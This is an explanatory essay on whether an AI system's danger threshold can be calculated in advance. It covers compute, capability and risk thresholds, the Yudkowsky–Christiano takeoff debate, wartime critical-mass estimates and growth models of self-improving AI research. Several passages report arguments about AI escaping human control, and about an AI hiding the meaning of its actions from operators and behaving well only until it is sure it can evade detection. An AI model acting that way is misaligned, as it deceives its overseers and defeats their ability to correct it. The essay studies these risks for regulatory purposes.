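# Can the danger threshold of an AI system be calculated in advance, and what follows for regulation?

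## The question, and the comparison with critical mass

The danger threshold of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the level of capability at which it could cause or enable a catastrophe, given the safeguards around it and the people who have access to it. Researchers worry about cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, terrorists acquiring biological weapons with a system's help, and systems escaping human control. Governments and companies have begun to write limits into laws and policies to keep systems below that threshold, but they have no agreed method for working out where it lies.

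A chain reaction in uranium sustains itself only above a certain amount of material, called the critical mass, which depends on the uranium's shape and surroundings. Physicists could estimate that amount before anyone had assembled it. If AI had an equivalent threshold, a regulator could ask scientists for one number, subtract a safety margin and permit all development below the result.

*Where are the red lines for AI?*, a forum post from August 2022, considers what a worldwide law against "dangerous AI" would have to prohibit. The candidate properties in the post include the breadth of a system's abilities, its complexity, how hard it is to understand from outside, how much it knows about the world, whether it keeps changing after it is switched on, and how much computing power it has. Another is strategic awareness, meaning that a system represents itself as part of its surroundings and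 as something its own decisions can affect. The post gives no cut-off for any of these, and concedes that the law would more likely face gray areas of increasing danger than a clear boundary. It also warns against using human ability as the standard, since a system that was superhuman at strategy and persuasion might start a war even if it couldn't recognise a picture.

### What a regulator could limit

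A current AI system is built around a model, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these parameters. Computers run examples through the model, measure the error in its output, adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeat. A model's training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) this takes, where each operation is a single step of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. Researchers often use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, to find out what the trained model can do.

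*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes limits by the quantity they refer to. A compute threshold is a limit on training compute. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP (ten trillion trillion floating-point operations). It classes general-purpose models trained with more than this as posing "systemic risk" and places stricter duties on the companies that provide them.

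A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt once a model reaches it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023 that tied specific abilities to specific safety measures. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar policies, and together the three documents covered weapons of mass destruction, hacking, persuasion and autonomous action.

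A risk threshold specifies a probability and a size of harm rather than the model's abilities. American aviation has used one for decades. A failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and her co-authors found no AI company with a clear limit of this sort in 2024. Their own example for AI, which has placeholders instead of numbers, is that a system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing X amount of economic damage by more than Y percentage points.

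Training compute is by far the easiest of these quantities to measure, and a company can forecast it from its plans before a training run begins. But compute matters to a regulator only because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable, and researchers disagree about how long that will remain true. Capability, in turn, matters only through what somebody does with it or what the system does by itself. A model that helps chemists find medicines might also help a terrorist find toxins. Whether anyone dies then depends on how many such people exist, how skilled and determined they are, whether they can get access to the model, and how well the rest of society has prepared. Predicting capability from compute, and then harm from capability, therefore requires additional facts at each step.

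A good risk estimate would include all of those facts, which is why Koessler and colleagues call risk thresholds the ideal basis for a decision. But they think present estimates are too unreliable for that. They recommend compute thresholds as a first filter for models that deserve scrutiny, and capability thresholds as the main trigger for action. Risk thresholds would play an indirect role, by helping to set the capability thresholds.

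### What "in advance" can mean

A company makes its largest decisions when it starts a big training run and when it releases the finished model. A prediction made before training can use only the ingredients, such as the compute, the data and the design. This is the closest parallel to the physicists' calculation of critical mass, because the model does not yet exist.

A test before release measures a model that already exists and already runs on the developer's machines. That may be early enough for a danger that arises only when the public or criminals get access. But Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, write in *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that AI development could get out of control once systems can automate all of AI research, and that this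 could happen quietly inside a laboratory. In that case, a test just before release would come too late.

In its loosest sense, "in advance" means before serious harm occurs but after people have started using the model. Regulators can then learn from near misses and from small injuries that hint at larger ones. This works if harm grows in stages, but not if the first serious accident is the catastrophe.

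### Tipping points and drawn lines

The word "threshold" covers two different things, and the comparison with uranium concerns only one of them.

At a tipping point, a system's behaviour changes by itself. The multiplication factor, k, governs a nuclear chain reaction. It is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. The reaction dies out when k is below 1 and grows when k is above 1, a threshold that no committee chose or could change.

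A drawn line is a point on a gradual slope where people have decided to act. Koessler and her co-authors cite an example from British nuclear regulation. The regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Nothing happens inside a power station when its estimated risk passes one in 10,000. An experiment could prove a physicist's figure for a critical mass wrong, but not the British limit, which can only be stricter or laxer than people want. A country with other priorities might set it elsewhere.

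People choose compute, capability and risk thresholds as the values above which they want more safety measures. If a tipping point exists and scientists can locate it, a regulator could set a threshold just below it, leaving a safety margin. If expected harm instead rises gradually with capability, scientists can at most show how fast it rises. Someone still has to decide how much harm is too much, taking into account the benefits of the technology and the cost of precautions.

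### Minds as atomic piles

The comparison between intelligence and a chain reaction is almost as old as the computer. In the paper that proposed the Turing test, Turing (1950) answered an objection he attributed to Ada Lovelace, that a machine can do only what people tell it to do. He wrote that one could picture a machine responding to an idea a person puts into it and then falling quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. Or one could picture an atomic pile (a nuclear reactor) of less than critical size, in which a neutron entering from outside causes a disturbance that dies away. In a sufficiently large pile, the same neutron causes a disturbance that grows until it destroys the pile.

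Turing thought that most human minds were subcritical, meaning that an idea presented to one of them produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. A fairly small proportion were supercritical, and in these one idea might prompt others, which prompted more, until they formed a whole theory. He placed animals firmly among the subcritical. Then he asked whether anyone could make a supercritical machine. He was discussing originality and did not connect the question with danger. He also gave no way of counting ideas and no estimate of how large such a machine would have to be. He said that the passage was not a convincing argument, and classed it among "recitations tending to produce belief".

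Yudkowsky has used the pile for a different purpose, to argue that a catastrophe could arrive with little warning. He was responding to *Takeoff Speeds*, a 2018 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. ("Takeoff" means the transition from AI with modest influence to AI that transforms or overwhelms the world.) Christiano argued that before anyone has incredibly powerful AI, someone will have very powerful AI, so the world will already be changing fast when the most dangerous systems appear. He put this in measurable terms by predicting that world output will double within a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

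When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay in writing, Yudkowsky accepted that weaker systems would come first but argued that this was no comfort. He wrote that the first critical nuclear pile, assembled in a Chicago squash court, was preceded by an almost critical one by one hour. Earlier experimental nuclear systems produced little net power. He added that the Wright brothers also built prototypes, but that these were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower.

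Yudkowsky's example compares a nuclear pile with a multiplication factor of 0.999 to one with a factor of 1.001. The two are built almost identically, but over 10,000 generations of fission, the reaction shrinks by a factor of about 22,000 in the first and grows by about the same factor in the second. He expects something similar from AI that improves AI. If each round of improvement makes the next one smaller, this kind of progress dwindles, but a slight gain in ability could be enough to make each round larger than the last.

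Besides a feedback loop, he proposed other mechanisms, including a change in the circumstances a system faces. An AI that could hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators would have good reason to do nothing suspicious, because they would catch it. An AI that was very sure it could hide everything would not have that reason, so a small increase in ability could completely change its conduct. He rejects inferring effects from inputs, because a forerunner may contain 95% of the technology and have less than 10% of the impact.

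### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky and Soares use biology as evidence that intelligence itself has thresholds. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from the same online supplement, they point out that human and chimpanzee brains contain the same main parts. Humans have a more developed prefrontal cortex and some differences in wiring, but no extra module for engineering. At the level of gross anatomy, the main difference is size, by a factor of three or four. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, yet humans became able to travel to the Moon, while chimpanzees got no part of the way. They argue that someone who looked only at the brains would have had trouble saying where the threshold was.

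They do not claim to know where the corresponding line is for AI. No one knows which change carried our ancestors over theirs. It may have been communication, abstract thought, or several abilities that worked together only once each was good enough. Some of these may be irrelevant to AI, because language models had a good deal of language and science from the start. In their view, a model three or four times larger than today's might be enough, or it might take a new design and a decade of research. The factor of three or four is not a forecast either. By their own rough count, based on an unofficial figure for OpenAI's GPT-4, models grew about a thousandfold in four years.

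The two writers who argue most strongly for the analogy also think nobody can currently calculate the threshold. They compare humanity to a person sprinting towards a cliff edge in darkness and fog, and conclude that because there may be a threshold, people must act soon, before they are certain. Their larger argument, that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, does not depend on a threshold. It requires only that AI systems keep improving, quickly or slowly, until they surpass us.

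Christiano had already answered the argument from chimpanzees in his 2018 essay. He argued that evolution did not select for the ability to build reactors, and that a trait that is not selected for can change abruptly as a by-product of something else. AI developers, however, do select for usefulness. They will adopt any general ability as soon as it helps a little, so it should appear early in a weak form and improve from there. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. He replied that, whatever evolution was selecting for, a fairly small change to an ape's brain opened up many fields at once, which shows that such changes exist. The two therefore disagree about whether the search for useful products will lead developers through a long series of intermediate systems or straight to something far more general.

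### Danger by degrees

Christiano's alternative is continuous acceleration. At some point AI doubles the speed of the whole field of AI research. Perhaps six months later it doubles the speed again, and three months after that, again. He reasoned that if some system could run away in a day, then years earlier another could have run away in a month, and would have done so first. When Yudkowsky spoke of the first system to pass a multiplication factor of 1, Christiano called models of that kind "bonkers".

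Christiano did allow for one kind of jump. If people refuse to use AI to speed up AI research, or cannot, and then one day become willing, he thinks a sudden takeoff is very likely. A human decision would cause that jump, even though capability had risen smoothly. He also remarked that his disagreement with Yudkowsky seemed to produce few differing predictions about the years before takeoff, and the two had trouble finding anything to bet on. This makes it hard for a regulator to tell from today's trends which of them is right.

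Other writers attribute the gradualness to how society adopts technology. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point draws on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who has noted that technologies with broad uses, such as electricity and the internet, took years or decades to spread. In his account, a country's ability to absorb such a technology often matters more than its ability to invent it. The atomic bomb showed its effect instantly, whereas a powerful AI might change little until people had built other things around it. Together with the point Koessler and her co-authors make about malicious actors and preparedness, this means that the danger threshold can't be calculated from the model alone, because the same model could be safe enough in a world with good defences and limited access but too dangerous in a world without them.

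*Where are the red lines for AI?* takes the opposite position on access. Its list of dangerous properties omits an internet connection because someone could add one later, by accident or on purpose, without changing the system. It compares such a system to dynamite, which is dangerous even with no lit match beside it. A commenter on the post objected that dynamite is explosive from the day it is made, while a learning system gains much of its power through contact with the world.

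Even a real tipping point might be hard to recognise from outside. After the first Soviet atomic test, aircraft fitted with paper filters collected radioactive samples from the air, but some senior American officials refused to believe the result until they saw further intelligence. The Modern War Institute essay predicts that there will be no equivalent way to detect superintelligence. Rival governments would probably not know when one of them had crossed the threshold, and people might be slow to agree that anyone had.

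## How physicists calculated critical mass, and where they were wrong

Physicists first estimated the critical mass of pure uranium-235 in 1940, revised the figure repeatedly over the next five years, and compared it with measurements on uranium metal in 1945. Their first estimate was too small by a factor of more than seventy. Their method was sound, though, and the way they corrected the estimate shows what such a calculation needs.

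### Why there is a critical size

Uranium-235 makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium and is the rarer of its two main forms, or isotopes. When a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and two or three new neutrons. Each new neutron bounces from nucleus to nucleus until it splits another one, is absorbed by a nucleus without splitting it, or leaves the metal. The multiplication factor k depends on how often each of these outcomes occurs.

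Suppose a block of uranium had no edges, so no neutrons could escape. *An elementary method to determine the critical mass of a sphere* (Lamoreaux, 2025) lists 2.57 neutrons per fission for the fast neutrons that matter here, and its constants imply that about 94% of the neutrons a nucleus absorbs cause a fission. Multiplying the two gives a k of about 2.4. In a real block some neutrons escape, which lowers k, and k is exactly 1 when about 59% of them escape.

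A small sphere loses more than that, because most of its uranium is close to the surface. Doubling the radius gives eight times as much uranium to produce neutrons, but only four times as much surface for them to escape through. So as the sphere grows, a smaller share of neutrons escapes and k rises smoothly, until production and loss balance at one radius. The mass of that sphere is the critical mass. A sphere has the least surface for its volume, so any other shape needs more uranium.

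### A worked estimate

To turn this into kilograms, physicists need to know how far a neutron travels before it interacts with a nucleus, which they describe using cross-sections. A nucleus's cross-section for a reaction is the size of the target it presents to a passing neutron, measured in barns (one barn is 10^-24 square centimetres). If the fission cross-section is larger, a neutron splits a nucleus sooner, so fewer neutrons reach the surface.

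Chadwick (2021), in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*, gives the formula that Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, used during the war, and applies it with modern constants. For uranium-235 these are a density of 18.9 grams per cubic centimetre, 2.57 neutrons per fission (written ν), a fission cross-section of 1.24 barns, and a transport cross-section of 5.0 barns. The transport cross-section includes all collisions except those that leave the neutron travelling forwards.

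At this density, a cubic centimetre contains about 4.84 × 10^22 nuclei. Multiplying that number by the cross-section for an event, such as fission, and taking the inverse gives the average distance a neutron travels before that event. The distance is about 16.7 cm for fission (λf) and about 4.1 cm for a collision that changes the neutron's course (λt). Neutrons therefore zigzag and diffuse through the metal, much as ink spreads through water.

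In a sphere that is just critical, the neutrons that fission adds at each point must equal those that drift away from it. Every fission uses up one neutron and produces ν, a net gain of ν − 1, or 1.57. The solution of the diffusion equation has the neutrons densest at the centre and thinning out to zero at the surface, and this pattern fits only one radius:

R = (π/√3) × √(λf × λt / (ν − 1))

With the numbers above, R is about 12.0 cm, which gives a uranium sphere weighing about 137 kg. This is far too high, because the simple theory assumes that there are no neutrons at the surface, when neutrons are escaping through it. A more exact treatment divides the radius by 1 + 0.9(ν − 1)σf/σt, where σf and σt are the fission and transport cross-sections. Here the divisor is 1.35, which reduces the radius to about 8.9 cm and the mass to a little over 55 kg.

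A modern computer simulation, which follows individual neutrons at their various speeds, gives 46 kg for a bare sphere of pure uranium-235. The wartime formula is about 20% too high in mass but only 6% too high in radius. Lamoreaux gets 47.8 kg by counting a neutron's random steps instead of solving a diffusion equation. He also cites 49 kg for metal containing 93.7% uranium-235, which is about as pure as weapons material gets.

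The calculated critical mass is sensitive to the fission cross-section. If everything else in the formula stays the same, raising the cross-section from 1.24 to 1.5 barns cuts the critical mass to about 36 kg, and raising it to 2 barns cuts the mass to about 17 kg. This is mainly because mass is proportional to the cube of the radius, so a small percentage error in the radius becomes roughly three times as large in the mass. *Novel Time-Independent Model for Determining the Critical Mass of a Fissile Nuclide* gives a similar example using a different method. Increasing the fission cross-section from 1.22 to 1.3 barns, and the scattering cross-section in proportion, lowers the critical mass from about 56 kg to 46 kg.

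### Frisch and Peierls

Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist at the University of Birmingham, derived a formula for critical mass in 1939. For ordinary uranium it gave a figure in tonnes, and he concluded that his paper had no relevance to weapons. Then Otto Frisch, who had come to Birmingham that summer, asked what would happen with pure uranium-235. In a secret memorandum of March 1940, the two estimated its critical mass at 0.6 kg.

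Chadwick traces the mistake to the fission cross-section, which Frisch and Peierls took to be 10 barns. They seem to have relied on an experiment in Paris that had measured all collisions in natural uranium, most of which do not cause fission. Frisch said in a 1967 interview that he had put in "a vastly optimistic figure". Some of their other constants were also wrong, but those errors mattered much less. The Los Alamos formula gives a critical mass of 0.44 kg with the memorandum's constants, and about 68 kg if only the cross-section is changed, to 1.24 barns.

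Better evidence had been in print since 1939, when the American physicist Merle Tuve published a measurement implying a fission cross-section of about 0.4 barns. James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron, noticed that this conflicted with the original figure. He also suspected that Tuve's value was too low, because the physical size of the nucleus suggested a value nearer 1.7 barns. So he started a programme of measurements at Liverpool. Frisch soon measured 2.3 barns at Birmingham, which was still too high but ruled out the original figure.

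The British government's MAUD Committee, which grew out of the memorandum, estimated the critical mass in its secret 1941 report, giving 9 kg as the most likely value and 43 kg as the pessimistic one. An American committee under the physicist Arthur Compton gave a range of 2 to 100 kg. The table shows some of the constants that Chadwick collected and the critical masses reported at the time.

| Estimate for a bare uranium-235 sphere | Fission cross-section (barns) | Neutrons per fission | Critical mass (kg) |
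|---|---|---|---|
| Frisch and Peierls, 1940 | 10 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| MAUD Committee, 1941, most likely | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| MAUD Committee, 1941, pessimistic | 1.5 | 2.5 | 43 |
| Oppenheimer, 1943 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 60 |
| Bethe, 1943 | 1.6 | 2 | 83 |
| Modern constants, full simulation | 1.24 | 2.57 | 46 |

The calculations were also a source of error. *Neutronics Calculation Advances at Los Alamos* (Sood, Forster and colleagues, 2021) reports that simple diffusion theory gave 200 kg at the start of the Los Alamos project in 1943, and that a more exact version reduced this to 60 kg. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, presented the lower number, but Chadwick got 77 kg when he put Oppenheimer's constants into the formula. The physicists of 1943 had the fission cross-section too high and the number of neutrons per fission too low, but by luck the two errors partly cancelled.

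Their stated ranges were also a little too narrow to include the modern value of 46 kg. The MAUD Committee's pessimistic case was 43 kg, and in March 1943 the physicist Richard Tolman gave 30 kg, plus or minus 15. Both were still much closer than the 1940 estimate.

Frisch and Peierls were nevertheless right about the most important point, that a critical mass existed and was small enough for a bomb. Whether pure uranium-235 has a critical mass depends on how many neutrons each fission releases and what share of absorbed neutrons cause another fission. The overall size of the cross-sections only determines how big the sphere has to be. Governments could therefore act on the memorandum even though its estimate of 0.6 kg was badly wrong, because an aircraft could also carry the correct mass of 46 kg.

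A safety officer would see these errors differently from a weapon designer, because an estimate of critical mass that is far too low can still keep people safe. Someone who believed that the critical mass was 0.6 kg would have handled uranium with needless caution, but someone who believed the early figure of 200 kg might have stacked up 100 kg and died.

### Approaching the threshold from below

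For most of the war, nobody at Los Alamos could check the critical mass directly. Uranium-235 was so hard to separate that the first metal spheres arrived only in October 1944, and the larger ones in April 1945. Physicists could still measure the constants used in the calculation on tiny samples, because a nucleus has the same cross-section in a speck of uranium as in a large sphere. By Chadwick's account, uncertainties in the nuclear data often exceeded 25 to 50% at the start of the project and were often below 5 to 10% by 1945.

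Once there was enough material, the physicists could approach the threshold gradually. A piece of uranium below the critical mass still multiplies the neutrons from an outside source. Each source neutron starts a chain that dies out, and the average number of neutrons in the chain is roughly 1/(1 − k), which is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. The inverse of this number falls as the assembly grows and reaches zero at the critical size. Sood and colleagues describe how experimenters at Los Alamos added material, measured the multiplication, plotted its inverse, and extended the line to zero to find the critical radius.

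Enrico Fermi's group had used the same idea in Chicago. Their reactor, Chicago Pile-1, was a stack of graphite blocks containing natural uranium. The graphite slowed the neutrons, which made them more likely to cause fission. The group counted neutrons as the stack grew and predicted from the trend that it would become critical at about the 57th layer. They stopped there, with neutron-absorbing cadmium rods still inside. On 2 December 1942, they pulled out the last rod in stages and checked the neutron count at each one. *The atomic bomb* (2026) gives that date for the first self-sustaining chain reaction. The group had therefore predicted the threshold that Yudkowsky uses as his example of a sudden one.

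The physicists also had time to respond after crossing the critical threshold. When uranium-235 splits, the fragments release about 0.65% of the neutrons later, after anything from a fraction of a second to about a minute. Chicago Pile-1 reached a k of about 1.0006. If all its neutrons had come out immediately, the reaction rate would have doubled roughly every second. Because the pile needed the delayed neutrons to sustain the reaction, doubling took a minute or more, which gave a person enough time to push a control rod back in.

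This grace period ends when k exceeds about 1.0065. The immediate neutrons can then sustain the reaction without the delayed ones, and in a lump of metal it grows far too fast for anyone to stop. Frisch later crossed this second threshold on purpose at Los Alamos. In an account that *Critical Assemblies* (2021) reproduces, he describes how his group dropped the missing piece of uranium through a hole in the middle of an assembly, so that for a few milliseconds the whole could sustain a reaction on immediate neutrons alone.

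### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

The Manhattan Project's physicists also tried to calculate a threshold they could not approach gradually. In 1942, at a small meeting in Berkeley, Edward Teller asked what an atomic explosion would do to the air. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy if they collide hard enough. If a bomb made the air hot enough for fusion, and that fusion heated the surrounding air enough to fuse too, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

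Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, told the story in a 1991 interview. Horgan published the transcript in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Oppenheimer was alarmed and went to tell Compton, his superior. Meanwhile, Bethe worked on the problem and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. Emil Konopinski, another physicist at Los Alamos, then studied the reaction in more detail.

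The best-known version of the argument is a Los Alamos report, LA-602, which Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in August 1946. Like the theory of critical mass, it compares a gain with a loss. Hot air gains energy when nitrogen nuclei fuse. It loses energy when its electrons emit radiation, which escapes because air is transparent to it. The reaction can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss.

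Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists assumed the worst. In one version of the calculation, every collision between two nuclei led to fusion, as though nothing repelled them. They assumed that each fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts, the yield of the most energetic reaction they thought at all likely, and that all of this energy stayed where it was released and heated more air. Even so, the air always lost more energy than it gained from fusion. The ratio of loss to gain fell as the temperature rose, but never went below about 1.6.

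The real margin was much larger than the ratio of 1.6 suggests. That ratio applies at around a hundred billion degrees, while the air around a bomb of that period reached about one million degrees. Heating enough air to the dangerous temperature would have taken a bomb with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres, and in a fireball that large the electrons would lose further energy by another process.

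Bethe (1946) had already made a separate argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that March. The centres of ordinary stars are at about 20 million degrees and contain the same elements as air and water. If those elements could burn explosively at such temperatures, the stars would have used them up. In fact, the reaction between hydrogen and carbon takes millions of years in the sun. Bethe also pointed out that the nuclear collisions involved have less energy than those physicists routinely produced in laboratories, and that the theory had proved reliable in low-energy experiments. He considered the existing bombs safe "by enormous margins", but insisted on a new analysis before anyone tested an improved bomb.

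Bethe denied the popular story that the physicists went ahead with the first test explosion, Trinity, in July 1945 while still thinking it might destroy the world. When Horgan asked whether he had been completely certain at the test that it would not, he said yes, and that his real worry had been that a component he had helped design might fail. Fermi did take bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire, but as a joke to relieve the tension.

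The supposed odds come from the novelist Pearl Buck's 1959 interview with Compton. According to Horgan, Buck reported that Compton had approved the test after calculating that the chance of a runaway reaction was slightly less than one in three million. Other retellings put it at three in a million, nine times as high. Bethe said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, and the 1946 report contains a ratio of energies but no probability. Neither probability is good evidence of what the physicists believed or what risk they were willing to take.

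Still, the surviving report is dated a year after the test, so it can't show exactly what they had established beforehand. Teller wrote to Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with later weapons, because their conclusions had then relied on longer extrapolations. The 1946 report also ends less confidently than it begins. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller mention a distant possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way, and they call further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and no satisfactory experiments supported it.

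### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected an explosion equivalent to about 6 million tonnes of TNT, but the actual figure was 15 million. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that year.

The fuel contained two isotopes of lithium. A neutron striking lithium-6 produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The designers relied on this reaction and treated the lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium, as practically inert. But a fast enough neutron splits lithium-7 into helium, tritium and another neutron. The bomb therefore had far more fuel than its designers had accounted for.

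The energy missing from the Bravo prediction came from a reaction that was not in the calculation, so more careful measurements of lithium-6 would not have improved the prediction. Frisch and Peierls, by contrast, had the right process in their formula but the wrong value for its cross-section, so a more careful measurement would have improved their answer.

Gaps in knowledge posed less of a risk to the study of the atmosphere because Konopinski and his colleagues wanted an upper limit, so they assumed the most dangerous value wherever they lacked a measurement. The Bravo designers wanted a best estimate, and they in effect counted lithium-7's contribution as zero where they lacked knowledge of it. But even an upper limit holds only if the calculation includes every relevant process, as Konopinski and his colleagues acknowledged in their 1946 report when they mentioned some other mode of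 burning.

### Working close to a known threshold

People who handle enriched uranium and plutonium today can calculate k accurately for almost any arrangement, but they still keep it below 1 by a margin. An engineer first tests the computer program against experiments in which the true value is known, to find out how far it tends to err. *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* (Hutchinson, Alwin and colleagues, 2021) uses the wartime experiments in much the same way, analysing them with a modern program and modern nuclear data. The engineer then allows for that error and for uncertainty in the materials and dimensions, and subtracts a further margin for whatever the analysis may have missed. American rules for storing reactor fuel commonly limit k to 0.95, with the uncertainties included.

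A second rule, the double-contingency principle, deals with changes in the surroundings. A process should be designed so that an accident can't happen unless at least two unlikely and independent things go wrong at the same time. For example, if a spill of water could otherwise make a vessel critical, something else, such as the vessel's shape, must keep k below 1 during the spill, even if spills are rare.

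These habits come partly from accidents, and Hutchinson and colleagues say the lessons of the first four helped shape the field. In August 1945, Harry Daghlian was building a wall of tungsten carbide bricks around a plutonium core at Los Alamos when he dropped a brick onto the core. The bricks reflected escaping neutrons back into the plutonium. Chadwick notes that an assembly with a reflector typically needs a little less than half as much material as a bare one. Nine months later, Louis Slotin was lowering a beryllium shell over the same core, using a screwdriver to keep the shell from closing, when the screwdriver slipped. Both men died of radiation sickness. The amount of plutonium had not changed in either case. Los Alamos then stopped assembling such experiments by hand and had people operate them from a distance.

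Later accidents happened mostly in factories. In 1999, workers at a fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, took a shortcut and poured uranium solution from buckets into a wide tank meant for another step. The tank ended up with about 16 kg of uranium, against a limit of 2.4 kg, and two of the workers died. Investigators know of 22 such accidents at processing plants up to that year, and have attributed none of them to a faulty calculation. The staff were often doing something unusual, and had let the material collect in a vessel of the wrong shape or in too high a concentration without knowing how close they were to the threshold.

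### What made the calculation possible

Whether a chain reaction grows depends on a single number, k, which accounts for every relevant factor, including the amount of uranium, its purity, its shape and what surrounds it. Physicists therefore did not have to debate which properties of a uranium sphere were dangerous or how to weigh them. They also knew in advance that the behaviour changes when k is 1. A similar calculation for AI would need a quantity of this kind, and evidence that its critical value corresponds to actual danger.

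Physicists knew most of the laws that connect k to the ingredients before the project began. Sood and colleagues trace the equation for neutrons back to one that Ludwig Boltzmann devised for gases in 1872. During the war, physicists found better ways to solve it. But when physicists failed to account for a relevant process, as at Bikini, a precise-looking prediction was badly wrong.

Physicists could measure each input separately, and the values still held when they combined them. A cross-section measured on a thin film in one laboratory applied to a heavy sphere in another. This let physicists reduce the 1940 error year by year before anyone had a critical mass of uranium to test. If the constants had changed with the size of the sphere in some unknown way, physicists could have learned little about large samples from small ones.

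Finally, physicists could experiment safely below the threshold and measure how close they were to it. A pile with a k of 0.9 is harmless, but it obeys the same equation as one with a k of 1.1, and its neutron count shows how far it is from the threshold. The physicists who studied whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere had no such intermediate steps and had to rely on pessimistic assumptions and evidence from the stars. Experiments on weaker AI models could serve the same purpose as the neutron counts only if those models show some measurable sign of how far away the danger is.

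## Theoretical models of an AI research loop that sustains itself

AI systems already do part of the work of building their successors. If each system speeds up work on the next, progress could sustain itself roughly as a nuclear chain reaction does. The closest AI counterpart of k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes, would be the average number of further improvements that each improvement leads to.

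The mathematician I. J. Good proposed such a loop in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. But if each machine improves on its predecessor by less than the one before did, progress can stall even with no humans involved.

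Good's argument therefore depends on how much ability an AI gains by using its ability to improve AI. Yudkowsky (2013) called this the returns on cognitive reinvestment in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He used k as a metaphor for these returns and sketched an argument for each range of values. The argument for a k below 1, which gives an "intelligence fizzle", is that many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing power for each equal gain in performance. An AI that invested w units of thinking might therefore gain only log(w). If it invested a million units, it would gain about 14, and reinvesting those 14 would raise the gain by only one part in a million.

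If k were slightly above 1, the loop would resemble the world economy, in which people reinvest their discoveries and growth has been roughly exponential for many decades. A k far above 1 would produce Good's intelligence explosion. In support of this second possibility, Yudkowsky argued that our ancestors became more intelligent without needing exponentially more natural selection at each step, and that humans have never been able to use their discoveries to make their brains larger or faster, as an AI could.

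Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to predict when AI self-improvement would become self-sustaining as precisely as Fermi predicted the nuclear chain reaction in Chicago, because Fermi understood uranium far better than anyone understands how hard it is to improve a thinking program. He also pointed out that an AI with aims of its own might find a way around an obstacle, whereas a heap of uranium doesn't push the control rod back out.

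### The growth equation

Most recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general. Let S be the level of AI software, meaning how much a given amount of computing power achieves. When S doubles, a developer needs half as much compute to train an equally good model. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put the improvement between 2019 and 2026 at a factor of 700 for models that match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Let R be research effort. Then

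growth rate of S = c × R^λ × S^(−β)

where c is a constant. Economists usually assume that the exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time get in each other's way and duplicate work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and research effort stays the same, the growth rate halves every time S doubles.

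A fixed number of human researchers would therefore make slower and slower progress, in percentage terms. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to S. Replacing R with S in the equation gives

growth rate of S = c × S^(λ − β)

with a different constant c. Growth accelerates if the exponent is positive, which means that λ is larger than β, or that r = λ/β is greater than 1.

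If research effort doubles once, progress speeds up and then slows as ideas get harder to find. The ratio r is the number of times software doubles before its growth rate returns to where it started. When AI does the research, every doubling of software also doubles research effort, which leads to r further doublings. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord uses r for a different expression, 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 in exactly the same cases as the ratio.

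Suppose β = 1 and the first doubling takes a year. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last, and ten doublings (roughly a thousandfold improvement) take 5.8 years. At r = 1, they take ten years. At r = 0.8, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last, and ten take about 20 years. The r = 1.2 case requires a λ of 1.2, above the usual limit. A λ of 1 and a β of 0.83 also give r = 1.2, but each doubling then takes about 11% less time than the last.

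Software keeps improving even when r is below 1, whereas a chain reaction with k below 1 dies out. The change at the threshold is also much more gradual for software. Ten doublings take 10.3 years at r = 0.99 and 9.7 years at r = 1.01. Yudkowsky's two nearly identical piles ended up very different because he let them run for 10,000 generations of fission. That many generations can pass in a fraction of a second, while a single generation of AI models takes months.

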